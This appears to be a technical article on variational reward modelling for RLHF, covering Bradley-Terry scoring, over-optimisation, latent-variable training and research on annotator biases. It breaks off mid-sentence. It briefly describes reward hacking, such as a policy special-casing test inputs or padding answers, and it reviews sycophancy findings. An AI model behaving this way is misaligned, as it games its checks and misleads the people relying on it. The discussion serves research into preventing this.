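# Variational reward modelling: latent-variable models of human preference judgements and resistance to reward hacking

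## Reward models, over-optimisation and latent variables

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to prompts, with the score meant to reflect human preference. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many of these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

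RLHF is one of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes it from instruction tuning, which comes earlier and teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and from a newer kind of training on problems whose answers a program can check. He associates RLHF mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

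A reward model's score only approximates what people value, so a language model trained hard to maximise it can produce responses that score well but are not good. Variational reward modelling (VRM), a method from March 2026, is one of several attempts to fix this by changing what the reward model assumes about human judgement. A standard reward model maps text directly to a score, while VRM and related methods add latent variables between the two and infer them from the data.

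### From comparisons to scores

The usual reference point is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its developers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a model of their choices has to predict the probability that they prefer one response to another. To build the reward model, the developers took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead.

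Getting from two such numbers to a probability takes one more assumption. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A network trained this way is a Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model.

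Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. Two annotators choosing independently with that probability would agree on this pair about 70% of the time, which is close to the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate over all their pairs.

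Training lowers the following loss, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the annotator chose the answer that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.20 and the gradient pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient pushes the scores towards each other, about four and a half times as hard.

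The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. This is why the InstructGPT developers had to fix a zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged zero. More importantly, the data do not record why an answer was preferred. An answer that won because it was accurate and one that won because it looked thorough leave the same kind of record, and the BT model combines both reasons into a single score.

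### Training the policy on the score

In reinforcement learning the model being trained is the policy, written $\pi$. The developers want responses with high scores, but they also want the policy to stay near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. The usual objective combines the two:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

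The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is useful because most of the comparisons behind the InstructGPT reward model came from policies close to the starting one, so the data gave the least support to its scores far from that policy. To do the maximising, most of the relevant studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small, limited steps. Best-of-n applies the same kind of pressure without further training of the policy, by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with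 the highest score.

The objective has an exact solution, given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference policy produces the two answers from before equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better-scored answer by 4.5 to 1, the same odds as the annotators' predicted preference. Developers set $\beta$ much lower. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses 0.05, or 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. At 0.05 the ratio becomes $e^{30}$, roughly ten trillion to one. This figure is only an indication, because real training runs stop well short of the optimum and the range of scores differs between reward models. Still, a low $\beta$ can turn a modest difference in score, whether correct or not, into near-certainty in the policy.

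The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that increasing the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though it warns that this result may be sensitive to the settings used.

### Over-optimisation and spurious cues

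Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is the form of this in which training pushes a learned reward so far that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Observing it requires comparing the proxy reward, which the training maximises, with a more trusted gold reward. Gao and his co-authors use a larger reward model as the gold reward in their experiments. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which over-optimisation begins only where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

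Length is the standard example of how this happens. Suppose annotators like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model can fit the comparisons fairly well by adding, say, half a point for every extra hundred words. This does little harm on the training data, where the longer answers usually are better. But training the policy raises the probability of anything that scores well, and 300 words of padding add 1.5 points. The reward model predicts that 82% of annotators would prefer the padded answer to the same answer without the padding, when in fact most of them would find it worse.

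Length is a spurious cue here, meaning a property that correlates with preference in the data but is not what people value. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also count phrasing patterns and stylistic quirks as spurious cues in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They attribute the problem to noisy, inconsistent annotation and to deep networks' tendency to learn any shortcut that fits the data.

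Noise and spurious cues do different damage, which matters when judging any remedy. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues calculate that the expected gain in gold reward is then the gain in proxy reward times $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) / (\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, and the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises. In their experiments, however, the gold reward rose and then fell, so independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. A spurious cue such as padding, which earns points but makes the answer worse, could produce such a fall.

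Penalising length targets one known bias, but Duan and colleagues object that such corrections generalise poorly to other biases, and developers do not know all the biases in advance. A more general aim, stated in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), is a reward model that keeps the information relevant to human preference and filters out the rest. However, if long answers win more often in the data, length helps to predict the winner and is therefore relevant by a purely statistical test. Distinguishing such a cue from quality requires something besides the fit to the comparisons.

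### Two senses of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal. In the padded answer, the flaw is in a learned model of preference. Reward hacking can also happen in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) defines as taking the reward from an answer checker, a rule-based evaluator or executable tests, with no learned reward model. For example, a policy can pass the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

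In that second situation, the fault is in the grader or the environment around it, so a better account of human judgement would not fix it. VRM and the related latent-variable models learn from comparisons between responses, and their developers did not test them on faulty graders or test environments. The evidence about them therefore concerns the exploitation of learned preference models, which is what "reward hacking" means from here on unless otherwise stated.

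### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is never observed and must be inferred from data. For example, a baker without a thermometer can't observe whether her oven is running hot and must infer it from the bread. She knows from experience that the oven runs hot on 20% of mornings, that 60% of loaves burn when it does, and that 10% burn when it doesn't. This morning the first loaf is burnt.

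The 20% is her prior, the distribution she assumes for the latent variable before seeing the loaf. She wants the posterior, the distribution after seeing it. The total probability of a burnt loaf is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$, and hot mornings contribute 0.12 of that. So the probability that the oven is running hot is now $0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6$.

In larger models, the sum in the middle becomes hard to compute because it runs over every possible state of the hidden causes. One oven with two states gives two terms, but forty hidden causes that are each on or off give $2^{40}$, more than a trillion. When the latent variables are continuous and a neural network connects them to the data, the sum becomes an integral that generally has no closed form. Bayes' rule divides by this quantity, so the exact posterior can't be computed without it, which is why exact inference is called intractable.

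Variational inference replaces the calculation with a search. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(z)$ over the latent variable $z$ and adjusts $q$ until it is close to the posterior. Closeness to an unknown posterior sounds impossible to measure, but for observed data $x$ there is an identity that gets round this:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} \; + \; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

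The last term, the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, is never negative, so the part in the brace cannot exceed $\log p(x)$. This part is therefore called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Because the left side does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO must bring $q$ closer to the posterior. Computing the ELBO requires only the prior, the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ and samples from $q$. Its first part measures how well hidden causes drawn from $q$ explain the data, and its second part subtracts the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior.

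The baker can check this on her oven by trying three values for the probability that it is hot:

| Guess $q(\text{hot})$ | Fit to the burnt loaf | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.94 | 0.00 | −1.94 |
| 0.60 | −1.23 | 0.38 | −1.61 |
| 0.95 | −0.60 | 1.34 | −1.94 |

A guess of 0.95 explains the burnt loaf best, but the KL term outweighs this advantage. The ELBO is highest at the exact posterior, 0.60, where it equals $\log 0.20 = -1.61$.

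Searching for $q$ separately for each of hundreds of thousands of examples would take too long, so researchers train an encoder, a network that takes an example and outputs its $q$ in a single pass. They train it together with a decoder, the function that turns the latent variables into a prediction (for a reward model, a reward). Duan and colleagues show how the BT reward model fits this framework. Its network converts a prompt and response into a long vector of features, and a final set of weights turns the vector into the score. The vector is a single point, which amounts to a distribution with no uncertainty. A latent-variable reward model replaces that point with a distribution that has some uncertainty, and the KL term in the ELBO keeps this distribution close to a prior that the designers choose.

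The oven example makes the method look easier than it is, because the baker already knew what "hot" meant and how often a hot oven burns bread. Training a reward model requires learning the decoder along with the encoder, and a high ELBO does not guarantee that any latent variable corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as truthfulness.

### The proposal and the two questions

Liu and colleagues at Southeast University in China proposed VRM in a preprint of March 2026. They assume that someone judging an answer first weighs up what the prompt calls for and then reads the answer for qualities such as coherence. VRM therefore has one latent vector for the weights of the objectives and another for the semantic features of the response, and it computes the score from both. They present this as a remedy for reward models that pick up spurious correlations. By early October 2026,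 no peer-reviewed version, revision or independent replication of the preprint had been found. VRM is easy to confuse with Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, a separate method that lets users steer a reward model after training by showing it example preferences, described in the ICML paper *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*.

Whether VRM represents how people judge and whether it makes the reward harder to exploit are separate questions. A reward model could mirror the steps of human judgement and still reward padding at one of them. It could also get those steps quite wrong and still resist exploitation, merely because the KL term keeps its latent variables from fitting every quirk of the data.

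## A model of how a judgement is made

Someone comparing two answers about mixing medicines will probably care more about safety than someone comparing two limericks. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this observation into the reward model and gives each step of the assumed judgement its own mathematical form. Each form involves an assumption about how people judge.

### Weights from the prompt

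The first step produces the objective weights $w$, a vector with one entry for each of $K$ objectives. VRM gives this vector a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ a neural network computes from the prompt $x$:

$$w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^1, \dots, \alpha^K)$$

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so each draw gives one weight per objective. The average weight of objective $k$ is $\alpha^k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$ values, and a larger sum makes the weights vary less from draw to draw. With two objectives, $\alpha = (7, 3)$ gives average weights of 0.7 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Multiplying both values by ten keeps the averages and cuts the standard deviation to 0.05. Dividing the original values by ten raises it to 0.32, and about half of the draws then give one objective more than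 90% of the weight.

Because the weights add up to 1, a prompt can make safety matter more only by making something else matter less. The weights also can't be negative, so in a simple weighted sum, doing better on an objective never counts against a response. That is reasonable for truthfulness but not for jokes, which improve responses to some prompts and spoil responses to others. VRM would have to handle jokes in a later step, by counting the same joke as a merit or a fault depending on the prompt.

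Liu and colleagues call the objectives "high-dimensional" and the features of the response "low-dimensional", which is confusing because their data has only four objectives. These are instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which are scored separately in the UltraFeedback dataset. They don't say how many features there are, so there is no reason to think there are fewer than four. Elsewhere they describe the objectives as "high-level" attributes, which fits, because truthfulness is more abstract than fluency. Safety, their main example of an objective whose weight should depend on the prompt, is not among the four.

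### Features from the prompt and the response

The second step produces the semantic features $z$, a vector with $J$ entries. Another network reads the prompt and the response $y$ together, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big)$$

This is a multivariate Gaussian, with one bell curve per feature. The mean $\mu^j$ is the best estimate of feature $j$, and $\sigma^j$ is the uncertainty about it. (This $\sigma$ is not the logistic function, which shares the symbol.) "Diag" means that the errors are independent, so if the network overestimates a response's coherence, it is no more likely to overestimate its fluency. Liu and colleagues give coherence, fluency and relevance as examples of what the features might capture, but the distribution doesn't tie any particular entry of $z$ to any of them.

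Taken together, the two steps amount to the following factorisation:

$$p(w, z \mid x, y) = p(w \mid x)\, p(z \mid x, y)$$

The response $y$ does not appear in the first factor, so for a given prompt the weights have the same distribution whether the answers are excellent, dangerous or nearly identical. When VRM compares two responses, it uses one draw of $w$ for both but processes each response separately.

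The strongest assumption in the model is that the weights do not depend on the response, and there is a good practical argument for it. During reinforcement learning, the policy controls the response but not the prompt. If the weights depended on the response, the policy could learn to write answers that shift the weights in their favour, for instance by making a medical question look like a request for entertainment. Setting the weights independently of the response prevents this. The policy can still exploit errors in $z$, because $z$ depends on what the policy writes.

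### From weights and features to a preference

In the last step the decoder $r_\psi$ turns the weights and features into a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the judge prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid w, z_1, z_2) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(w, z_1) - r_\psi(w, z_2)\big)$$

VRM therefore keeps the BT rule for turning two scores into a probability and changes only where the scores come from.

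A simplified example shows what the weights do. It has two objectives, safety and helpfulness, with one feature each, and a linear decoder, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. VRM's actual decoder is a learned function and need not be linear. Response A scores −1 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and response B scores 2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness.

| Weights (safety, helpfulness) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted preference |
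|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | −0.10 | 1.55 | B, with probability 0.84 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.70 | 0.65 | A, with probability 0.74 |

The features are the same in both rows, but the preference reverses. The two responses tie when safety has a weight of one third.

In VRM itself, a different prompt would change the features as well as the weights, because the network that computes $z$ also reads the prompt. This makes it hard to know which part of the model does the weighting. Even if $w$ stayed the same for every prompt, the network could produce the reversal by computing a larger safety feature on dangerous prompts. An ordinary BT reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn to prefer caution on some prompts and not on others. VRM adds a separate place, $w$, to represent these prompt-dependent preferences, and the hope is that training will lead the model to represent them there.

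The mathematics also differs from the verbal account. When Liu and colleagues derive the training objective, they write the joint distribution of all the variables as $p(w)\,p(z)\,p(r, x, y \mid w, z)$, where the priors $p(w)$ and $p(z)$ are the same for every prompt. This would mean that a judge settles on the weights before reading the question. The prompt affects $w$ only through the encoder that infers it, while the KL term in the objective pulls the weights for every prompt towards one shared Dirichlet prior. To match the verbal account, that prior would have to depend on the prompt.

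### Random weights and elimination

VRM's training labels come from GPT-4 rather than from people, so its experiments can't show whether people judge this way. But psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people weigh attributes.

Economists have a close relative of VRM in the mixed logit model, which they use to predict choices such as which car a household will buy. It scores each option by a weighted sum of attributes, applies a logistic formula to the scores, and lets the weights vary at random. For two options with attribute vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of choosing A is

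$$P(A \succ B) = \int \sigma\big(w \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)\, f(w)\, dw$$

where $f$ is the distribution of the weights. With a linear decoder, known features and a Dirichlet distribution for $f$, this is VRM's assumed process.

Random weights can fix a defect of the BT formula. Suppose a traveller choosing between a week in Paris and a week in Rome would pick each half the time, but would pick Paris plus one dollar over Paris 95% of the time. In a BT model, Paris and Rome must then have equal scores, so Paris plus a dollar must also beat Rome 95% of the time. This is absurd, because a dollar won't settle the choice between two cities. Suppose instead that Paris scores 6 points higher than Rome under half of the possible weights and 6 points lower under the other half, while the dollar always adds 3. Paris plus a dollar still beats Paris 95% of the time, but it beats Rome only 52% of the time.

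McFadden and Train (2000) proved a general version of this result in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*. In a random utility model, a person assigns each option a value, which may be random, and picks the option with the highest value. Under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate the choice probabilities of any such model as closely as one likes. This supports the idea of random weights, but it does not guarantee that VRM can approximate them as well, because the theorem relies on a free choice of distribution for the weights and VRM restricts that choice to the Dirichlet family.

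VRM also loses part of the benefit when it supplies a reward for training, because PPO needs one number for each response. If that number is the average reward over the possible weights, Paris plus a dollar is again 3 points ahead of Rome. PPO then trains the policy as if Paris plus a dollar were clearly better, although the judges were evenly split.

A judge who makes no trade-offs is a harder case for VRM. In *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), Tversky proposed that people often choose by discarding options. The chooser picks one desirable aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser then repeats this with other aspects until one option remains. Someone renting a flat might first rule out every flat without a lift, even one with an excellent kitchen, and then every flat above a certain price.

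In the linear version of VRM, by contrast, a strength on one objective can always make up for a weakness on another. With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, response A loses to B because it is unsafe, but it would win if its helpfulness rose from 2 to above 7.5. A person applying a safety rule would still reject it. This matters under optimisation because a policy that can't easily make an answer safe may be able to make it look very helpful. A learned decoder could include a cut-off below which nothing else counts, but VRM's design doesn't require one.

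Elimination by aspects is itself a random utility model, so McFadden and Train's theorem applies to its choice probabilities. A sufficiently flexible model with random weights could therefore predict the choices of people who eliminate options without weighing their attributes. Good predictions would not show that the steps in VRM match those of human judgement.

### Weights that depend on the task and the options

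VRM assumes that the prompt determines the weights. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) reported evidence against any such fixed set of weights in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. One problem described two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the participants who chose between the programmes picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. When the missing figure was the cost of the more effective programme, more than nine in ten gave an amount below $55 million, which implies that they would reject that programme at $55 million.

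The programmes were the same in both tasks, but people gave more weight to lives when choosing between programmes than when matching values. Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give extra weight to the most prominent attribute when they choose. Preference data for language models consists mostly of choices, so by the same reasoning it may overstate the importance of whatever annotators see as the main point of a prompt.

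Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect in ratings of language-model outputs. Two groups of crowdworkers rated responses to the same prompts, and only the rating procedure differed. One group rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other first checked each response for a list of errors, such as irrelevance or repetition, and then gave an overall rating. For almost every type of error, the overall rating correlated more strongly with the error in the group that used the checklist.

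If every judgement in a dataset follows the same procedure, VRM's predictions needn't suffer, because the network can learn the weights that the procedure produces. But those weights then reflect the procedure as well as the prompt. Mixing datasets that used different procedures would give the network conflicting weights for similar prompts, with no input to distinguish the procedures.

The options themselves can also change the weights. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more on average. The number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, so it carried little weight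 when people saw only one dictionary.

Some apparent changes of this kind aren't a problem for VRM. If two responses are equally safe, safety doesn't affect the comparison in a linear model, however high its weight, because the difference is zero. But with fixed weights and separately read responses, VRM can't represent a trade-off between two attributes that changes with the alternative response. Annotators usually see two answers side by side, while users usually see one, so a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons may learn weights that don't apply to users.

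### What preference labels respond to

Studies of preference data give more support to the other part of VRM's account, the idea that a judgement combines a modest number of qualities. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons that Anthropic released. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the annotators' choices:

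$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The prior on each weight is centred on zero, so the regression does not assume in advance that a feature helps or hurts.

This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The result supports VRM's use of a few features. It gives less support to weights that change with the prompt, because Sharma and colleagues used the same weights for every prompt and came within one percentage point of the large model. The features already included some of the context, since whether a response matches the user's beliefs depends on what the user wrote. Still, judged against the large model's accuracy, changing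 the weights with the prompt could have improved predictions only slightly on this dataset.

The researchers chose the 23 features themselves. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features in the data. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input with a small number of active features, on these differences. It had 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature from examples, and a logistic regression measured how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for length.

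Across seven datasets, the features predicted the preferred response with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC measures ranking accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model with access to the full text reached 0.766, so about four active features per pair recovered roughly two thirds of its improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against annotators' written explanations for 5,000 comparisons. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results apply to questions of taste and values, because the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

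The same analysis shows why one set of weights can't fit all the data. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public site where users vote between two models' answers. On HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt on HH-RLHF.

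The best case for prompt-dependent weights comes from Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The annotators didn't seem hostile to the subject, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model with fixed weights could learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment. VRM could in principle confine the penalty to prompts where the subject is irrelevant, if its training data also contained prompts where it was relevant.

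However, Movva and colleagues found no improvement in prediction when they embedded the prompt together with the response. They suggest that the response often reveals what the prompt asked for. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1,000" makes the budget clear. The result weakens the case for a separate path from the prompt to the judgement but doesn't rule one out, because adding the prompt to an embedding is a different test from letting the prompt change the weight of each feature.

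In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether weights depend on the prompt. They used a language model to grade how much preferred and rejected responses agreed with users' claims. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. Their measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. It was 10.6 points on HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment.

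These averages combine prompts with very different margins. On Chatbot Arena the margin was 7.8 points when little depended on the claim and 16.3 when the stakes were high. A weight that varies with the prompt could capture that difference. But on HH-RLHF the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose, and on Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 on Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast between datasets to the instructions and the annotators. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them can't isolate either cause. If the explanation is right, though, $w$ should also depend on the instructions or the annotators, and VRM computes it from the prompt alone. Annotators within a dataset differ too. Most of those in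 Community Alignment favoured bulleted lists over paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Cues inside the judgement

Modelling the steps of a judgement can filter out spurious cues only if those cues do not influence the judge. Length is such a cue when good answers merely happen to be long. If a cue does mislead the judge, an accurate model of the judge will include its effect.

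Agreement with the user's mistakes is one such cue. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and matched corrections with sycophantic answers that argued persuasively for the misconceptions. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Their errors came from failing to spot a false argument rather than from a need for flattery, since they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because each was the best of 4,096 samples according to a reward model, so the experiment is more a stress test than an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary data.

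Sycophancy in finished models does not come only from labels like these. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, before any preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In preference training, the models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a policy optimises a learned reward. Its results do mean that sycophancy in a released assistant is weak evidence about what its preference labels rewarded.

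The clearest evidence that a cue affects the judgement itself concerns assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then labelled a subset of the responses more carefully themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
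|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers and less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for authoritative ones. The researchers' labels cover only a subset and are not independent of the study, but the gap is large and the two rates move in opposite directions.

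Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. In a separate regression of overall ratings on ten types of error, refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. An annotator can therefore underrate an error either by missing it or by noticing it and giving it little weight.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant to the question but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each quality. This would reverse the order in VRM, where influence runs only from the features to the verdict.

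Even if VRM's weights are exactly right, it can reward false confidence most on the prompts where accuracy matters most. If the reward model learns a truthfulness feature from judgements like those in the table, that feature measures how truthful a response seems, and an assertive tone raises it. If the tone adds one point to the feature and the decoder is linear, the reward rises by 0.1 when truthfulness has a weight of 0.1, and by 0.7 when the weight is 0.7.

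## Training by variational inference

VRM's training data record which response won, but not the weights the judge applied or the features the judge noticed. During training, the model has to infer both from the text while learning how to turn them into a reward.

### One comparison, step by step

Liu and colleagues start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, which converts a prompt and response into vectors of internal features. Two output networks, called heads, share this model as their backbone. The weight head computes the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$, and the feature head computes the means and standard deviations of the semantic features. Each head, together with the backbone, forms an encoder.

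Suppose a prompt asks about mixing medicines, and the judge preferred a careful answer to a careless one. To keep the arithmetic short, each response has a single feature here, and the decoder multiplies it by the weight of the first of four objectives. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The weight head outputs $\alpha = (4, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives the first objective an average weight of 4/7, or 0.57.
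2. The feature head outputs a mean of 1 for the careful answer and −1 for the careless one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both.
3. The model draws one set of weights for the comparison and one feature for each response. Say the first weight comes out as 0.6, the careful answer's feature as 1.2 and the careless answer's as −1.1.
4. The decoder computes rewards of 0.72 and −0.66.
5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 1.38 into a probability of 0.80 that the careful answer wins. The logarithm of this probability is −0.22.
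6. The KL terms subtract a penalty for moving the weights and features away from their priors.
7. Backpropagation computes how each parameter of the decoder, heads and backbone affected the result, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise it.

The result in question is the ELBO for one pair, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}} = {} & \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(w, z^+) - r_\psi(w, z^-)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid x) \,\|\, p(w)\big) \\ & - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y^+) \,\|\, p(z)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y^-) \,\|\, p(z)\big)\end{aligned}$$

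VRM averages this over all comparisons, and its full loss adds a term that supervises the weights.

The expectation at the start is the usual BT log-likelihood, averaged over the random draws. Uncertainty about the reward difference lowers it. For example, a difference of exactly 1.5 gives −0.20, but a difference that is equally likely to be 3.5 or −0.5 gives −0.50 on average. On its own, this term would drive the standard deviations towards zero, making the draws deterministic, but the KL terms counteract this.

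### What the penalties cost

The prior for each feature is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one response, summed over its features, is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \big( (\mu^j)^2 + (\sigma^j)^2 - 2 \log \sigma^j - 1 \big)$$

A feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to the KL penalty, 0.50 from the mean and 0.32 from the reduced uncertainty. If the mean were 3, it would add 4.82 nats.

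The penalty limits how large a feature can be relative to its noise, but it doesn't cap the reward. It applies to the features and not to the decoder, which can multiply a small feature by a thousand. This multiplies the noise by a thousand too, so the ratio stays the same.

The prior for the weights is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$, and the penalty is

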